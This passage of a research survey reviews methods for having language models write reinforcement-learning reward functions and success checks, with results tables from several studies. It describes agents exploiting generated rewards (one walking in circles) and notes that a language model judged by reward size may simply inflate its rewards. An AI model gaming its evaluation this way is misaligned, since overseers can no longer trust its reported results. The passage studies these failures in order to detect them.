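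The paper's own method first varies the weights of the reward's parts on a set of training tasks and records how each change affects the task score. It uses these results to build a graph of which parts influence success, and the language model must then leave the other parts out of the reward. On six new tasks, the average success rate was 85% without any revision, compared with 9% when the language model guessed the graph from the task description. The useful information therefore came from the earlier task scores rather than from the model's understanding of the description.

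They also tested reward functions on recordings of a person controlling a real robot, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks. A good function should give a success a higher average reward than a failure. Functions that the language model wrote unaided did so in 53.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.5% with the graph.

### Diagnosing bad reward code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at why generated rewards fail in small grid worlds, where an agent must, for instance, fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common problems and a rarer one:

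- Small payments at every step add up until they outweigh the task. One function paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time.
- The model misunderstands the simulator. It confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or uses information that the simulator doesn't provide.
- The extra rewards are too small to guide the agent.

To repair a function, the program trains an agent on it for 500 episodes and applies simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns the language model that the agent may be exploiting the reward. If reward and success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the extra rewards may be too weak. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, can revise its function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs:

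| Task | No extra reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, the agent did best with no generated reward. In DoorKey-8×8, the outcome depended almost entirely on which reward function the model wrote. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 percentage points across repeated training runs on one function and 47.5 points across different functions.

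The diagnosis may have contributed little, because the revision prompt also included a general list of common mistakes. With this list but no diagnosis, the success rate in KeyCorridor was 70.7%, compared with 11.5% with neither. Wang and colleagues then gave the model the same list and a full description of the simulator before its first attempt. In six comparisons across three language models and two tasks, revision no longer produced a statistically reliable gain. Every first and final reward function in these tests used the simulator's actions and variables correctly, so better documentation can prevent much of the misunderstanding.

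Other work supports the same conclusion. *Eureka*'s usual prompt was not enough for a robot hand with over 70 state variables, but *Text2Touch* (2025) reports that listing every variable's name and type greatly reduced code failures. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol used the simulator's documentation to write functions that test whether a robot has completed a task. On 900 recorded attempts, four measures of their agreement with the official tests were between 95.9% and 98.2%. A yes-or-no test is easier to write than a reward that guides an agent step by step. FoG's score is closer to a yes-or-no test, so it may be more likely to be right than *Eureka*'s failure rates suggest, at least when the condition is clear and the variables are well documented.

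### Asking for preferences instead of code

Even a correct list of what matters leaves the question of how much each thing matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had a language model settle this by choosing between imagined outcomes. In their method, EARS, two copies of Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator. They discuss the task and write a few measurable features φ as code, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of a lockdown. The program then invents pairs of outcomes, each a list Φ of feature totals, and asks Gemini which is better. It looks for weights w that satisfy

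wᵀ(Φ_A − Φ_B) ≥ ε whenever Gemini prefers A to B

where ε is a small positive number. The finished reward is wᵀφ.

In an invented example, outcome A has 10 critical cases and 6 weeks of lockdown, and outcome B has 20 cases and 2 weeks. If Gemini chooses A, ten cases must count for more than four weeks of lockdown, so one case must count for more than 0.4 weeks. Further answers narrow the range of possible weights. EARS prioritizes questions about pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining possible weights, and it never runs the simulator.

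The researchers compared EARS with asking Gemini directly for reward code. They knew the true reward, so they measured how closely each generated reward's ranking of 500 recorded trajectories matched the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. Both methods received one of two descriptions of the objective. A language model wrote the "realistic" description to resemble what a careful person might provide, and the "privileged" description after seeing the true reward's code.

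| Objective | Realistic, code | Realistic, EARS | Privileged, code | Privileged, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: limit health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: limit cost and deaths | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: cases, lockdowns, stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

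Direct prompting clearly beat EARS only on the traffic objective that combined speed and safe distances, and only with the realistic description. Even there, it ranked the trajectories badly. Both methods were nearly perfect on average speed, where the true reward is a single average. A sixth objective added a political penalty to the pandemic task. With the privileged description, direct prompting did badly on this objective, while EARS reached 0.32.

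More detailed descriptions of the objective did not reliably improve direct prompting. For the first insulin objective, it scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the privileged one. These are averages of only three runs and vary widely, but they give no sign that a longer description solves the problem. EARS needs many more queries to the language model, and nobody has yet tested it with descriptions or preferences from real people.

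### Where the error comes from

A generated function can be wrong because the sentence leaves something out. The privileged description for the first insulin objective asks for a "non-linear transformation" that penalises departures from a target range, but it gives neither the target nor the shape. For a blood sugar level b of at least 1, the true penalty is

10 · [3.5506 · (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

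The penalty is zero at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. It rises to 25 at a level of 70, but only to about 8.4 at 208, which is equally far from 139. A programmer who had only the sentence might easily penalise both levels equally.

The realistic pandemic descriptions have a similar gap. They call for strict measures only when critical cases become significant, while the true reward penalizes having 1% of the population in critical condition as heavily as the strictest lockdown. The designer may not know such a number in advance. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) observes that task descriptions are often imperfect because language is vague, and that users refine their idea of good behaviour only by watching the agent.

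The model can also mistranslate a sentence that contains enough information. With the same realistic description, Gemini's code scored 0.27 on the first insulin objective, while EARS, using Gemini's preferences, scored 0.85. Information missing from the description can't explain most of that gap. The reward for walking forward is also a mistranslation, since nothing in the task required a long walk.

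Sometimes the state variables can't express the wish. According to the realistic description of the sixth objective, tightening rules while infections are low looks bad politically. The true reward has no measure of public opinion, so it penalizes raising restrictions while infected, critical and dead people together make up less than 0.5% of the population. This proxy would be wrong if the public were worried about an outbreak abroad. EARS removes goals that its language model classifies as unmeasurable, so some wishes may never be turned into code.

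A designer could tell these errors apart by giving the sentence and the list of variables to a good programmer. If the programmer needs to ask what the designer meant, the sentence is incomplete. If the programmer understands the request but has no variable to express it, rewording won't help, and the robot needs another sensor or a score based on images. If the programmer easily writes the right function, the error came from the language model, and better documentation or another attempt may fix it.

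### Errors that no score reveals

The rule that caught the circling agent compares an agent's reward with its success rate, so it needs a definition of success. Wang and colleagues also tried the rule on two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, which are usually rewarded for moving forward and have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and rewards of around 2,000, so it flagged exploitation in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

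The researchers replaced the rule with one that checks whether the reward is rising, which stopped these false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. A rising reward is weak evidence of progress, because the reward also rises when an agent learns to exploit it. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that a language model judged by the size of the rewards it writes may simply make them larger, so its system uses the robots' success rate and completion time to judge the model instead.

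Reward-free training has the same difficulty. Suppose a designer wants a robot to stay off its back, and the generated check misses backward flips, much as an early version of FoG's code missed flips with a negative angle. With invented numbers, two finished agents might compare like this:

| Measurement | Correct check | Faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of floor covered | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with flips, by the generated check | 0% | 0% |
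| Episodes with flips, by a person watching | 0% | 40% |
| Success at carrying a cup upright | 90% | 50% |

If the same code both trained the agent and measured compliance, an automatic report would contain only the first two rows. The cup task exposes the error, but someone has to think of that task. A task of reaching a point on the floor would not expose the error if the robot can roll there.

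When a task has no score for success, a language model can supply one, though some of these substitutes are more likely than others to repeat the original mistake in the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) has the model derive its own measures of success from the task description. The system found rewards as good as Eureka's or better, though the average candidate failed and the search needed several runs. If the description is incomplete, the measures can leave out the same things as the reward.

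For the racing game Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 compare videos and driving data from pairs of trained agents, and one of the researchers commented on the winner after each round. The resulting agent was competitive with one trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long period. A video can reveal a backward flip that the code misses. Recorded successes and failures, like those from the real robot, allow a check with fewer resources before training starts, but only for the behaviour they cover.

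A score can also mislead if it comes too early. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied partly trained agents, continued training each copy with a different reward and compared the results on the real task. The ranking of the rewards was unreliable while the agents were still weak. In a cabinet-opening task, agents that used the reward closest to the task from the start had an average final success rate of 2.2%. Agents that began with a reward for coarse progress and switched after a short warm-up reached 16.3%, though results varied widely between runs. A designer who tested a generated score only at the start of skill discovery could therefore reject a good one or keep a bad one.
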